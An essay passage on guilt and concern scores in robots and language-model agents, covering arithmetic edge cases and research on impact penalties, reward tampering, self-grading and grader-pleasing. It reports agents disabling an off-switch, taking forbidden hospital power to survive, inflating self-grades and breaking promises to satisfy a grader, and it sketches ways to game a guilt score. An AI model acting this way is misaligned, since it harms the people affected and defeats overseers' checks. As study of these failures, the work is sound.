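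Arkin's guilt formula could fail in the same way. It multiplies an infinite weight by the number of friendly casualties, and when that number is zero, standard computer arithmetic returns NaN, which would make the helicopter's entire guilt total NaN. A rule that disables the bombs "if guilt is at or above the threshold" would then do nothing, and the helicopter would keep its bombs after killing two noncombatants. The team's simulation produced an ordinary total, so its code must have avoided this, but a literal implementation of the published formula might not. For a restrict-only design, a safer rule is "keep the bombs only if guilt is below the threshold".

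### A floor, a subtraction and a margin

A common repair is to put a floor under the denominator. If the robot treats any guilt below 0.01 as 0.01, it never divides by zero, but its decisions are no more sensible. When the woman coughs, E is still 0.05, and 0.05 ÷ 0.01 is 5, so the robot still goes in. When she has fallen after a week of complaints, 0.9 ÷ 0.5 is still 1.8, so it stays out.

The choice of floor also has an important effect on the robot's moral decisions. When predicted guilt is zero, a floor of 0.01 lets the robot enter at an empathy of 0.02, while a floor of 0.1 requires 0.2. A programmer might choose either number just to prevent a crash. A higher floor is more cautious, but the robot then treats all guilt values below it alike.

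The designer could avoid division by rewriting the gate:

go in if E − 2G is at least 0

This gives the same answers as the ratio for any guilt above zero. When guilt is zero, it always permits entry, because E is always at least 0. A robot with no empathy and no guilt therefore enters without a reason, although the ratio gate with the safer wording would have kept it out.

Requiring a margin, such as E − 2G ≥ 0.3, helps. The table compares this version with the others, using the "permit" wording throughout.

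| Empathy | Guilt | Ratio | Ratio with a floor of 0.01 | Difference | Difference with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Go in | Go in | Go in | Go in |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | Go in | Go in | Go in | Stay out |
| 0.05 | 0 | Go in | Go in | Go in | Stay out |
| 0 | 0 | Stay out | Stay out | Go in | Stay out |

With the margin, the robot needs some positive reason to enter even when it predicts no guilt. But the margin also keeps the robot out in the third row, where empathy is more than three times guilt. That is the wrong decision if the woman has fallen.

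The margin also doesn't help when the zero is wrong. Suppose the code that predicts guilt has crashed and left its value at 0. If E is 0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the robot goes in, just as it would if the code had predicted no guilt about the woman's privacy. The program needs a separate way to record a missing value. The Green Web Foundation recommends this in a format for reporting carbon emissions, where an organisation marks an impact as zero if it doesn't exist and as null if nobody has measured it. If the guilt value is null, the robot could stay out and call the carer. The carer would then get more calls, and the woman would wait longer if the carer is busy.

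### A denominator in alignment research

Researchers who study how to keep AI agents from doing unintended damage have had to deal with a similar denominator, without any emotions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted an agent that would behave cautiously even if its designers had given it the wrong reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing:

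score = reward − λ × (penalty ÷ scale)

The penalty adds up the sizes of the changes across all the auxiliary goals, whether they are increases or decreases, and λ sets its weight. The scaling term corrects for arbitrary units. Without it, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty, although the action would be no more harmful. The scale can be the penalty for some mild action or, if all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

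In this formula, dividing by a very small scale makes the penalty huge and the agent overly cautious, whereas dividing by very little guilt in the bedroom door example makes it easier to break a rule. A scale that is too large is more dangerous, because it makes the penalty for serious side effects too small.

Turner and colleagues assume the scale is positive and give no rule for what the agent should do if it isn't. That is reasonable when the scale comes from positive rewards, but a scale based on the effect of a mild action might be zero if that action has no measurable effect.

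An earlier version did have such a rule. In a 2018 LessWrong post, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a device that makes a single paperclip, with the impact of making it as the unit for measuring all other impacts. If the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing gets a penalty of 1.01. The agent's utility can never exceed 1, so it does nothing. The post describes this happening to an all-powerful agent that can undo anything. Making a paperclip has no lasting effect on what that agent can achieve, so the unit is zero and the agent stays idle.

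The post also considers an agent that tries to make the unit larger, which would shrink its other penalties. Any action expected to do this gets the same penalty of 1.01. The agent can also measure 50 similar small actions and use the smallest impact above zero that it has ever calculated, so the unit can only fall. This protects against manipulation, but a single mistaken reading close to zero would make the agent far too cautious from then on.

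A reader of the post worried that the agent might never do anything useful. The reader pointed out that a penalty permanently fixed at 1.01 would satisfy all but one of TurnTrout's criteria for a good measure of impact.

The 2019 formula has no special rule against raising the scale, but its ordinary penalty gives some protection because it also counts increases in ability. Suppose the agent's total ability is 30 and one action would raise it to 300. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 6, while the reward for completing the task is 1. If the agent instead raises its ability by 5% at a time, it needs 48 actions, and the penalties total about 1.6. The total is smaller because the scale grows with the agent's ability, so each later increase is divided by a larger number. This arithmetic ignores how the agent values future rewards, but it shows why a denominator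 that depends on the agent's own situation needs checking.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) divides the penalty only by the number of auxiliary goals. That number is constant, so it cannot reach zero during a task and the agent cannot change it. However, λ no longer has a consistent meaning. With the 2019 scale, an agent whose λ was above 1 never ended a task by reaching the goal, whatever the environment. Without that scale, designers must find a suitable value by testing. In one game, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but also cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At 5, the agent received no reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also drops the scale and instead adjusts the weight of the penalty after each outcome. Its guarantee holds only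 if the weight can rise high enough.

### Harms too small to register

A threshold removes trivial guilt, but it can also hide a serious intrusion that happens in small steps. Suppose opening the bedroom door fully has a guilt potential of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.2, so predicted guilt (G) is 0.2. If E is 0.35, E − 2G is −0.05, and the robot stays out with or without the margin. If the robot instead considers opening the door in ten small movements, each with a potential of 0.04, every movement is below the threshold and has zero predicted guilt. E − 2G is then 0.35 each time, which is enough even with the margin, so the robot can make all ten movements and open the door fully.

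This could happen unintentionally if the robot's motion planner divided every movement into short steps and requested permission before each one.

The designer can add up the potentials before subtracting the threshold, so that ten small movements count the same as one large one. But innocent events would also add up, so if brushing against the door counts as 0.04, five accidental touches would reach the threshold. The total therefore has to reset at some point, and a harm that spans a reset will again look smaller than it is.

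Decay can hide repeated harms even without a threshold. If guilt loses a tenth of its value every minute, intrusions that each add 0.1 and come ten minutes apart never push it above about 0.15. The robot could bother the woman all day without its guilt ever exceeding the level that two quick intrusions would cause. Slower decay would let the guilt build up, but would also keep the robot restricted for longer after a single mistake.

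Attainable utility preservation has a documented version of this problem. In one of the 2019 tests, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. With the experiments' discount of 0.4% per step, an auxiliary goal of staying switched on would have a value of 250 if the agent disabled the switch immediately. It would have a value of 249 if the agent did nothing for one step, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being switched off is about 250.

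The version of the agent that learned without a model of its environment did disable the switch, except when λ was above 1. The fix was to compare the outcome of acting and then doing nothing for several steps with the outcome of doing nothing throughout. An agent using this comparison passed all five tests, but it needed a perfect model of its small grid world. A home-care robot would have to predict the results of its actions in a real home.

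The 2018 post deals with harms that recur from one plan to the next. TurnTrout imagines a button that carries a penalty of 0.1 and is expected to bring a benefit of 0.5. If the benefit never arrives, the agent may keep pressing, because earlier presses don't count against a new plan. The solution is to count past impacts against later plans until the end of a fixed period, 100 years in the post's example. That works for an agent with one long assignment, but a home-care robot that counted every small intrusion for 100 years would soon be unable to do its job.

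### Offences that cost nothing

A ceiling on guilt can make a very guilty robot predict little or no additional guilt. Suppose the robot calculates G as the guilt that going in would add, and guilt cannot exceed 1. Going in normally adds 0.3, but it can add only 0.05 if guilt is already 0.95, and nothing if guilt is 1. G, the denominator, is then zero, and even a cough may be enough reason for the robot to enter. Reaching the ceiling is fairly harmless in Arkin's restrict-only design, because a robot at maximum guilt has already lost all its weapons.

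Ceilings also make the guilt from ten offences clear as quickly as the guilt from one. Suppose each offence adds 1, guilt loses a tenth of its value every minute, and a restriction ends when guilt falls below 0.3. With a ceiling of 1, the restriction ends after 12 minutes, whether the robot committed one offence or ten in quick succession. Without the ceiling, ten offences would keep it restricted for 34 minutes.

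In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) deliberately put no upper limit on the penalty for an AI's impact on the world, but they limit the value of its goal so that no gain can justify an enormous impact. The same arrangement would work for the robot, with a limit on empathy and none on guilt. The drawback is that errors in the guilt value would have no limit either. A faulty bump sensor that reports one collision a thousand times could produce so much guilt that the robot refuses to help in a real emergency.

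The designer could keep the ceiling but have the robot stop using the formula when guilt reaches it. The robot would then message the carer and could no longer decide for itself when to break a rule. This prevents it from committing further offences that add no guilt, but a sensor fault could also remove its discretion for as long as guilt stayed at the ceiling.

A measure can have the same problem even without an explicit maximum. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) tested agents that had to move a box to reach a goal. One measure depended only on whether the agent could return to an earlier state, so it did not distinguish between an irreversible move that left the box in a recoverable position and one that left it permanently stuck. An agent using that measure has no reason to choose the less damaging of two irreversible moves.

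### Values that never clear and values that flicker

To avoid division by zero, a designer might give guilt a resting value of 0.1 instead of zero. Suppose the robot loses access to the hall when guilt rises above 0.6 and regains it when guilt falls below 0.1. Guilt then decays towards 0.1 but never falls below it, so the robot never regains access.

A resting value above zero can also appear by accident. Suppose the appraisal code classifies the hum of the refrigerator as faint distress and adds 0.03 to concern every minute. Under the concern formula, concern loses a tenth of its value each minute, so it settles at 0.3, where the loss equals the addition. One thud then raises it to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, and the robot goes in without calling the woman's name.

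The designer could set the release value above the highest ordinary resting value, but restrictions would then also end sooner after a real offence. A weekly review could clear values that have stayed high for no good reason, but the carer would need to tell whether a high value came from a humming refrigerator or from a woman who really has been in distress all week.

Permission flickers when the value it depends on hovers around a threshold. After the thud and the unanswered call, concern is 0.75 and the robot can enter. One minute later, if nothing else happens, concern is 0.675 and the robot loses permission, though it may be halfway through the door. If the woman lying on the floor groans every two minutes and each groan adds 0.14, concern moves between roughly 0.66 and 0.75. The robot then gains or loses permission every minute and may go back and forth in the doorway.

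Engineers often solve this with hysteresis, which uses one threshold to switch on and a lower one to switch off. If permission begins at 0.7 and ends at 0.5, the groans keep the robot in the room. Even without them, it has four minutes before concern falls below 0.5, but a false alarm also gives it four minutes in the bedroom. Permission now also depends on how concern reached its current level. At 0.6, the robot may enter if concern has fallen from 0.75, but not if it has risen from 0.4. A carer would need to see both the level of concern and whether permission is on.

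### Coding errors and errors of meaning

A coding error makes the program do something its designer didn't intend, such as letting a robot into a bedroom because 0 ÷ 0 failed a comparison. A tester can find such errors without knowing any ethics, by trying zeros, infinities, missing values and the highest and lowest permitted numbers. Whether to write "block if below 2" or "permit if at least 2" is also a coding choice. The second is safer because a failed comparison then blocks the action, and it takes almost no extra work.

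A program can do every calculation correctly and still act on a wrong interpretation of the result. The gate E − 2G never divides by zero, but it still treats an absence of predicted guilt as permission. A ceiling that works exactly as written adds no guilt for the eleventh offence. To find these errors, someone has to ask what each extreme value would represent in the woman's home and whether the resulting decision is acceptable. A zero could mean that entering would do no harm, that the harm was below a threshold, that the robot is already saturated with guilt, or that the code never ran, and each of these calls for a different response.

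Both types of error also affect scores that aren't named after emotions, such as the race car's steering value and the rewards in the off-switch test.

An emotional name may still make some mistakes about what a variable means harder to notice. Guilt fades in people, so a decay rate seems natural. A ceiling also seems natural, because a person can seem as guilty as it is possible to be. Zero guilt sounds like a clear conscience, and therefore like a good reason to go ahead. If the designer had called the variable "unresolved intrusions", it would seem odd for the total to shrink by a tenth every minute when nobody had resolved any, or for the count to stop at a maximum while the intrusions continued.

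## Can an agent manage its guilt score instead of its conduct?

A home-care robot whose guilt score shrinks by a tenth every minute can intrude on the woman it cares for, wait for the score to fall, and intrude again. The robot is gaming the score if it does this because it has learned how the score works.

An agent can gain by manipulating a variable that steers its behaviour, because a bad value puts the agent at a disadvantage. Suppose a designer trains the robot to finish as many household tasks as possible. The robot needs to open the bedroom door a crack to ask the woman what she wants for lunch, but it may not do so while its guilt is above 0.3. It can keep guilt below 0.3 by disturbing her less, or by turning its microphones away so that it never registers her complaints. Both methods preserve its permission to open the door, and the second may let it finish more tasks. The robot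 doesn't have to feel guilt or dislike it for this to happen. If the value only appeared in a log that nobody acted on, the robot would gain nothing by changing it.

### Tampering with a reward

Most research on this problem concerns reward, the number that a learning agent tries to maximise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to tamper with the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the function's input. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), adds a third kind of tampering, influencing the people whose feedback trains the reward function. In the survey's example, an agent moves around a grid, and standing on certain squares switches part of its reward between −1 and +1. The designer wants the agent to stay off those squares,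 but stepping on one can turn a penalty into a reward.

The robot could lower its guilt score by altering the code that adds guilt, blocking the microphones that supply the evidence, or persuading the carer not to report an intrusion.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an especially simple case, a language model grading its own work. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. After each answer, the model gave itself a grade from 0 to 1. This grade was the reward in one version of the training, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer.

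If the model can always give itself a 1 and honest work earns at most 0.2, it earns at least 0.8 less in every honest round. Africa and Ting prove that this incentive to give itself the 1 exists however much the agent values future rewards.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while their quality stayed at about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, quality was about 0.20. Some of the gap between grades and quality was ordinary overconfidence, because models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so an agent can game a score and still do much of its work properly.

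A self-reported guilt score would be just as easy to change. Mopgar's trading agent, for example, rated its own dread, although nothing rewarded it for a low rating. A score that a separate program calculates from the agent's actions should be harder to change.

### Four agents and a hospital's power supply

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) built a score of that kind for language-model agents. Their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, puts four copies of the same model in a shared building for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. It can draw between 0.5 and 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or take 10 units from a city grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid and states that doing so harms people and is "a major ethical violation". Agents can also send messages, and can give each other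 power if they meet at a discussion table.

In the hardest version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to last until the end. The battery holds 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5. In the easier versions, the agents start with 15 or 30 units and don't need the battery.

Mohammadi and Yavari first ran 11 models without a guilt score. When power was scarce, the four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents used the grid 0.1 times per run on average, and 45% of them survived. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agents used it 36 times out of a possible 52, and all of them survived. They still used it 24.7 times when they started with 30 units each.

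The guilt system stores two numbers from 0 to 10, which Mohammadi and Yavari call cortisol and endorphin. Cortisol represents guilt and rises by 10 when the agent uses the grid. Endorphin represents satisfaction and rises by 8 when the agent gives or receives power, and by 5 for each turn at the discussion table. Both numbers fall by 1 each turn. When either passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the agent's prompt. For cortisol, the sentence describes "a strong sense of guilt" and an impulse to correct the mistake.

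Mohammadi and Yavari tested the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, two of the models with the most offences. They also tried removing guilt or satisfaction, adding a memory of past offences, and replacing the system with a fixed instruction that told agents from the start that they feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. The table shows the four agents' total offences per run, averaged over ten runs.

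| Condition | Gemini, power scarce | Qwen, power scarce | Gemini, power plentiful | Qwen, power plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 36.0 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Satisfaction without guilt | 33.1 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Guilt without satisfaction | 8.8 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt alone | 8.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

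The system clearly reduced offences in both models. Guilt accounted for most of the reduction in Gemini, which offended almost as often without guilt as it had before the system was added. Qwen also responded to satisfaction, especially when power was plentiful.

The basic system compares less favourably with the prompt alone. When power was scarce, the prompt worked about as well as the system for Gemini but much worse for Qwen. When power was plentiful, the prompt did better for both models. Qwen committed 18 offences in those ten prompt-only runs, and the reported spread implies that at least 11 came from a single run, so the prompt usually worked very well but failed badly once. A prompt can discourage the first offence, whereas the guilt score stays at zero until the agent has done harm. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to either method.

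The low counts may also reflect a lack of need to reoffend. A single offence brings in 10 units, so an agent that starts with 10 and uses the grid once has more than enough to survive. With memory and scarce power, Qwen averaged 3.9 offences, with a spread so small that nine runs must have had exactly four and the tenth three. This would happen if nearly every agent took power from the hospitals once and then stopped. The system may therefore have prevented unnecessary repeat offences but not the first offence, which the agents had most reason to commit.

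### Satisfaction from standing at a table

Under these formulas, an agent can improve its scores in several ways without behaving better. Suppose it uses the grid on two consecutive turns. The first offence raises its guilt from 0 to 10. Guilt then falls to 9, and the second offence can add only 1 because guilt is capped at 10.

Mohammadi and Yavari chose the decay so that the effect of an offence lasts about three turns. A second offence straight after the first keeps the guilt sentence in the prompt for about one extra turn, but the same offence much later would bring the sentence back for about three turns. An agent trying to minimise its guilt would therefore commit its offences in a row. It would do even better to save one for the last turn, because guilt would have no later turn to affect.

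The guilt score also counts only direct use of the grid. If an agent draws 5 units from the shared battery, twice its fair share, it can leave another agent so short of power that the second agent turns to the grid, and only the second agent becomes guilty. An agent could also ask another to use the grid and hand over the power at the discussion table. The first agent would then have the hospital's power, no guilt and maximum satisfaction.

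Satisfaction is easy to obtain even without that trick. An agent that stands at the table goes from 0 to 5, then 9, then 10 over three turns, even if it helps no one and nobody else is there. A transfer of power earns the same 8 points whatever its size, so two agents could pass one unit back and forth and both stay at the maximum.

One result looks a little like score management. When power was plentiful, the Qwen agents given only the prompt made 19.4 transfers per run, averaging about 2.4 units each, although every agent had started with more than twice what it needed. When power was scarce and a transfer might have saved another agent, they made only 1.9 per run. The agents may have been pursuing the satisfaction promised in the prompt, or they may have read the prompt as a request to share.

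The published measure of cooperation has a similar weakness, because an agent could raise its score just by sending more messages. Mohammadi and Yavari report that the system increased cooperative behaviour by more than 1,000%, based partly on a rise from 0.2 to 10.94 for Gemini. The 10.94 is the sum of 10.90 messages and invitations per run and 0.04 power transfers per agent per turn, so nearly all of it is communication. Actual transfers rose from none to 2.3 per run, a real but much smaller improvement.

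### Sin now, atone later

With the prompt alone, some agents planned how to deal with their guilt before they had done anything wrong. On turn 4 of one run, a Gemini agent reasoned that it had to use the grid to survive and would then go to the discussion table to "alleviate my guilt by transferring power to another agent". A Qwen agent planned to use the stolen power to help others later. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality", or "sin now, atone later".

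They write that this kind of planning never arose with the guilt system because the feedback came only after the act. But those agents had not been told about the guilt score in advance, so they could not plan for guilt before their first offence. The difference may come from what the agents had been told rather than when they received the feedback.

The version with memory partly tests this, because it recorded each offence together with the rise in guilt that followed, so an agent could learn that using the grid raises its guilt. Offences fell further in this version for both models, so knowing the connection did not make the agents behave worse within 13 turns. This is the best evidence for Mohammadi and Yavari's claim, although a lower count doesn't show whether the remaining offences were part of a plan.

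The memories recorded what raised guilt but not what lowered it, which in the formulas is only time. Giving power away raises satisfaction and leaves guilt unchanged, so the Gemini agent's plan to alleviate its guilt that way would not have worked. An agent that fully learned the rule would have no reason to atone. It could use the grid, wait three turns and use it again. A model trained to survive over thousands of runs would have many chances to discover this, or to learn to ignore the sentence about its guilt. Researchers could check by explaining the formulas to the agents, or by training them for longer, and then looking for consecutive offences or offences on the last turn.

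Atonement in DECIDE-SIM also goes to the other agents instead of the people harmed. After using the grid, agents with the guilt system apologised, invited the others to talk and offered them power. The people who lost electricity got nothing, because the simulation has no action that returns power to a hospital. A home-care robot would do much the same if it walked in on the woman while she was undressed and made up for it by carrying the neighbour's shopping. If that lowered its guilt score, the robot could earn permission to intrude by doing favours for somebody else.

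An agent in a bad state may do harm without trying to escape that state. To find out whether it is trying to escape, researchers have to vary whether the harmful act brings any relief. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested this by strengthening an internal pattern that language models use to represent pain. With the pattern strengthened, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models chose buttons that deleted things such as a user's photos in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% normally. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the pattern mainly disrupts harm avoidance, and that the models were probably not seeking relief. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, later found that one of these models usually deleted the photos even when the alternative was turning on a desk lamp. If a guilty agent offends again,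 its designer should therefore consider both that it may be managing its score and that guilt may have disturbed its judgement.

### The number or the sentence

One offence raises cortisol from zero to its maximum, so the number works much like a timer. A program with no guilt score could produce almost the same prompts by showing the guilt sentence for three turns after each use of the grid. When Mohammadi and Yavari removed guilt, they removed both the number and the sentence, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

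The wording of the sentence given to each agent probably matters a good deal. Mohammadi and Yavari write that the agents discovered apologies and power transfers without explicit instruction. But each agent read that it had an impulse to rectify its mistake, which is a strong hint. Agents also mentioned their high cortisol levels in their reasoning. Language models are trained on many descriptions of what guilty and stressed people do, so the words alone might have been enough to produce this behavior.

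Gerpe's *The Pro-Action Operator* leaves the same question open. Its design connects six thermostat-like regulators and describes their state in words in a language model's prompt. In repeated games where the agents could cooperate or betray, they adjusted how much they cooperated depending on their opponent. Gerpe lists "lexical priming", the possibility that the emotional words themselves cause the behaviour, among the explanations that still need controlled tests.

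A good control would replace the guilt sentence with a plain one, such as "You used the grid on turn 4, and people lost power." If offences fell just as much, the designer could drop the emotional language. With Mopgar's trading agents, a plain description of past losses worked at least as well as a story of suffering, which suggests this might happen. Another control would show the guilt sentence at random times. If that also reduced offences, the agents would be responding to a general reminder about morality rather than to a record of what they had done.

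If the sentence, rather than the number, influences the agent's behavior, the agent could game the system without changing the number. It would only have to learn that the sentence has no consequences.

### When guilt is cheaper than good conduct

In DECIDE-SIM, an agent gains 10 units of power by using the grid, and the guilt that follows does not reduce its power. The system works only as long as the model responds to the sentence describing its guilt. Guilt would not deter an agent that optimized only for its power supply.

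*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) studies what happens when guilt lowers an agent's score. The agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player can give up points so that the other gains more. Refusing always scores higher in a single round, but two players who both give do better than two who both refuse. Successful strategies spread because agents tend to copy others who score well.

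Guilt in this model is a counter that rises by 1 each time an agent refuses to cooperate. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent gives up some of its payoff to lower it. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare agents that feel guilty after a single refusal with agents that never feel guilty. Some of the guilty agents start cooperating after their first refusal. Others give up payoff every round to lower their guilt and keep refusing to cooperate.

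The agents that reform can outcompete the agents that accept the guilt penalty and carry on only if guilt lowers an agent's payoff more than cooperating does. Suppose cooperating lowers the payoff by 1 each round. If guilt lowers it by 0.4, an agent does better by 0.6 each round when it refuses to cooperate and feels guilty, so guilt does not deter it. If guilt lowers the payoff by 1.5, the agent does better by 0.5 when it cooperates.

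Increasing the guilt penalty helps only up to a point. In a population where every agent can meet every other, cooperation peaks when the penalty is about equal to the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating. At higher penalties, agents that cooperate from the start replace the guilt-prone ones, because they never incur the penalty for a first refusal. They also never stop cooperating, so guilt-free agents can exploit them and take over.

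An agent that feels guilty regardless of its partner's attitude keeps cooperating with partners that never feel guilty, and they exploit it. In a population where any agent can meet any other, guilt spreads only if it depends on the partner feeling guilty too, and only if checking this barely lowers the agent's payoff. When agents meet only their neighbours, guilty agents can form clusters that partly protect them. In simulated networks with a few highly connected agents, even guilt that ignored the partner's attitude became fairly common, provided that the benefit of cooperation was four times the payoff given up to cooperate.

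All four agents in DECIDE-SIM had the same guilt system, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent without one would exploit the others. Such an agent could keep using the grid and also collect the power that guilty agents gave away. A milder version might occur in a household with robots from two manufacturers, where the robot without a guilt score takes over every task that the other has lost permission to do.

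The evolutionary model has no strategy that interferes with the counter, so it can't show whether agents would tamper with it. But its result about penalties creates a problem for designers, because a larger penalty discourages an agent from offending and accepting the penalty but also makes tampering more worthwhile. The home-care robot gains much more by hiding an offence if it would lose every permission for a month than if it would lose one permission for an hour.

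### Pleasing whatever keeps the score

DECIDE-SIM can always detect when an agent has used the grid, but a home-care robot's appraisal code has to infer whether the woman minded an intrusion, and it will sometimes be wrong. If the designer uses the guilt score as a penalty in training, the robot will learn to act in ways that keep the score low, and the woman may still mind some of them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a similar tendency in language models. They use "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's work, including a monitor that watches it after release. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed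 about the grader.

The experiment used two copies of each model, each trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents covered both the grader and the leaders because a model that read only about the grader might assume that the leaders wanted the same thing. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

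Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers. These versions had received no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

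The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. Its behaviour also varied more with its belief about the grader in another test, which gave models a reason to falsify a report. Deliberately training a model to cheat strengthened this tendency to follow the grader's preferences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before such training and 86 afterwards. Kimi K2.5's shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

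The evidence of a change over time comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also have altered the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later versions absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend.

A low guilt score could hide the same problem as the 9% in the table. It might mean that the robot has stopped disturbing the woman, or that it has learned which disturbances the appraisal code misses. The designer can remove the most direct incentive to manage the score by keeping it out of training. In the self-grading experiment, models inflated their grades much less when the grades did not set the reward. But Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades to influence decisions about where people use them.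 Grader-pleasing also increased during the o3 run, which was meant to improve the model's general abilities, so training that had nothing to do with guilt might still teach a robot to look for a grader. The carer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the appraisal code, and could start by asking the woman how often the robot disturbed her that week.

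## Do affect variables make a machine easier to predict and supervise?

The woman can tell her carer how often the robot disturbed her, but not why. If the robot stores its concern as a number, the carer can look up the value at three o'clock, see which events raised it, and compare it with the threshold of 0.7. Engineers can also test the number, and perhaps prove something about it, before the robot enters anyone's home. This is the best argument for an affect variable, and it holds even if the variable has little in common with human emotion.

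### Explaining an action by an emotion

A robot may hold hundreds of beliefs at once, and a carer who asks why it entered the bedroom doesn't want to hear all of them. In *The Role of Emotion in Self-Explanations by Cognitive Agents*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2018) argue that simulated emotions can help the robot explain itself. If an appraisal model has attached a strong fear to one belief, the robot can mention only that belief. It can also explain where the fear came from and use ordinary emotion words. "I was worried because I heard a thud and she didn't answer" would give the carer most of the information she needs.

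Kaptein and colleagues did not test this on users, but people do seem to explain robots in this way. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes a study in which some online participants watched films of a humanoid robot coping with a distressing situation, while others watched a human actor do the same. Participants referred to emotions in explaining both, but slightly less often for the robot. For the human actor, the emotional content of an explanation depended partly on which style of coping the participant recognised. Kaptein found no such link for the robot, so designers still have little guidance on when a robot should mention an emotion.

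A longer trial was less encouraging. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, studied children with type 1 diabetes who used a health app with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot suggested activities, such as a quiz about blood sugar, and gave either no reason, a goal ("I want you to learn..."), or the same goal in emotional words ("It would make me happy if you learn..."). According to Kaptein, 48 children aged 6 to 14 took part. They followed 23% of the suggestions without a reason, 7% of those with a plain goal and 11% of those with emotional wording.

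The comparison covers only 15 of the children, and the two kinds of explanation did not differ reliably. Perhaps the children didn't read the longer messages, or decided they already knew what the activity would teach them. Following a suggestion is also a poor measure of understanding, since a child who understands the reason may sensibly choose something else.

The trial tested emotional language more than affect variables, because the app swapped one phrase for another without looking up a stored happiness value. If a home-care robot did the same, its carer could wrongly take "I was worried" to mean that worry had changed what the robot did. She could check the claim only if the log showed that concern had crossed the threshold and that the robot would otherwise have stayed out.

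Even a real stored value can hide the reason for an action. Kaptein's thesis also contains a framework that computes an agent's emotions from its beliefs and desires, then combines all emotions of one type into a total:

overall intensity = log₂(sum of 2^(10 × each intensity)) ÷ 10

Happiness of 0.7 about a new job, 0.6 about a new car and 0.3 about dinner gives an overall happiness of 0.76. The same formula turns eight separate fears of 0.4 into an overall fear of 0.7, so a carer who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the robot had one serious fear or eight small ones. She would need to see the individual fears, just as she would need to see the emotions that a system like EEGS discards when it selects one.

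### Proofs about ethical robots

A log helps people understand what a robot has done. Engineers can use formal verification to find out what it could do. One method, model checking, works through every state the program can reach, including states that nobody would think to test.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied model checking to a robot that predicts the result of each possible action before it moves. The robot gives each result a severity score, for example 0 if a person is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. It keeps the actions that are least bad for humans, then considers its own safety. It normally avoids bumping into people but may do so to stop someone from falling. The robot therefore doesn't need an affect variable to break an ordinary rule for a good reason.

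Dennis and colleagues checked the part of the program that chooses between actions on its own, without a simulated world. They gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad results, for a total of 65,536 cases. They proved that the program selects an action it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts that every other action would too.

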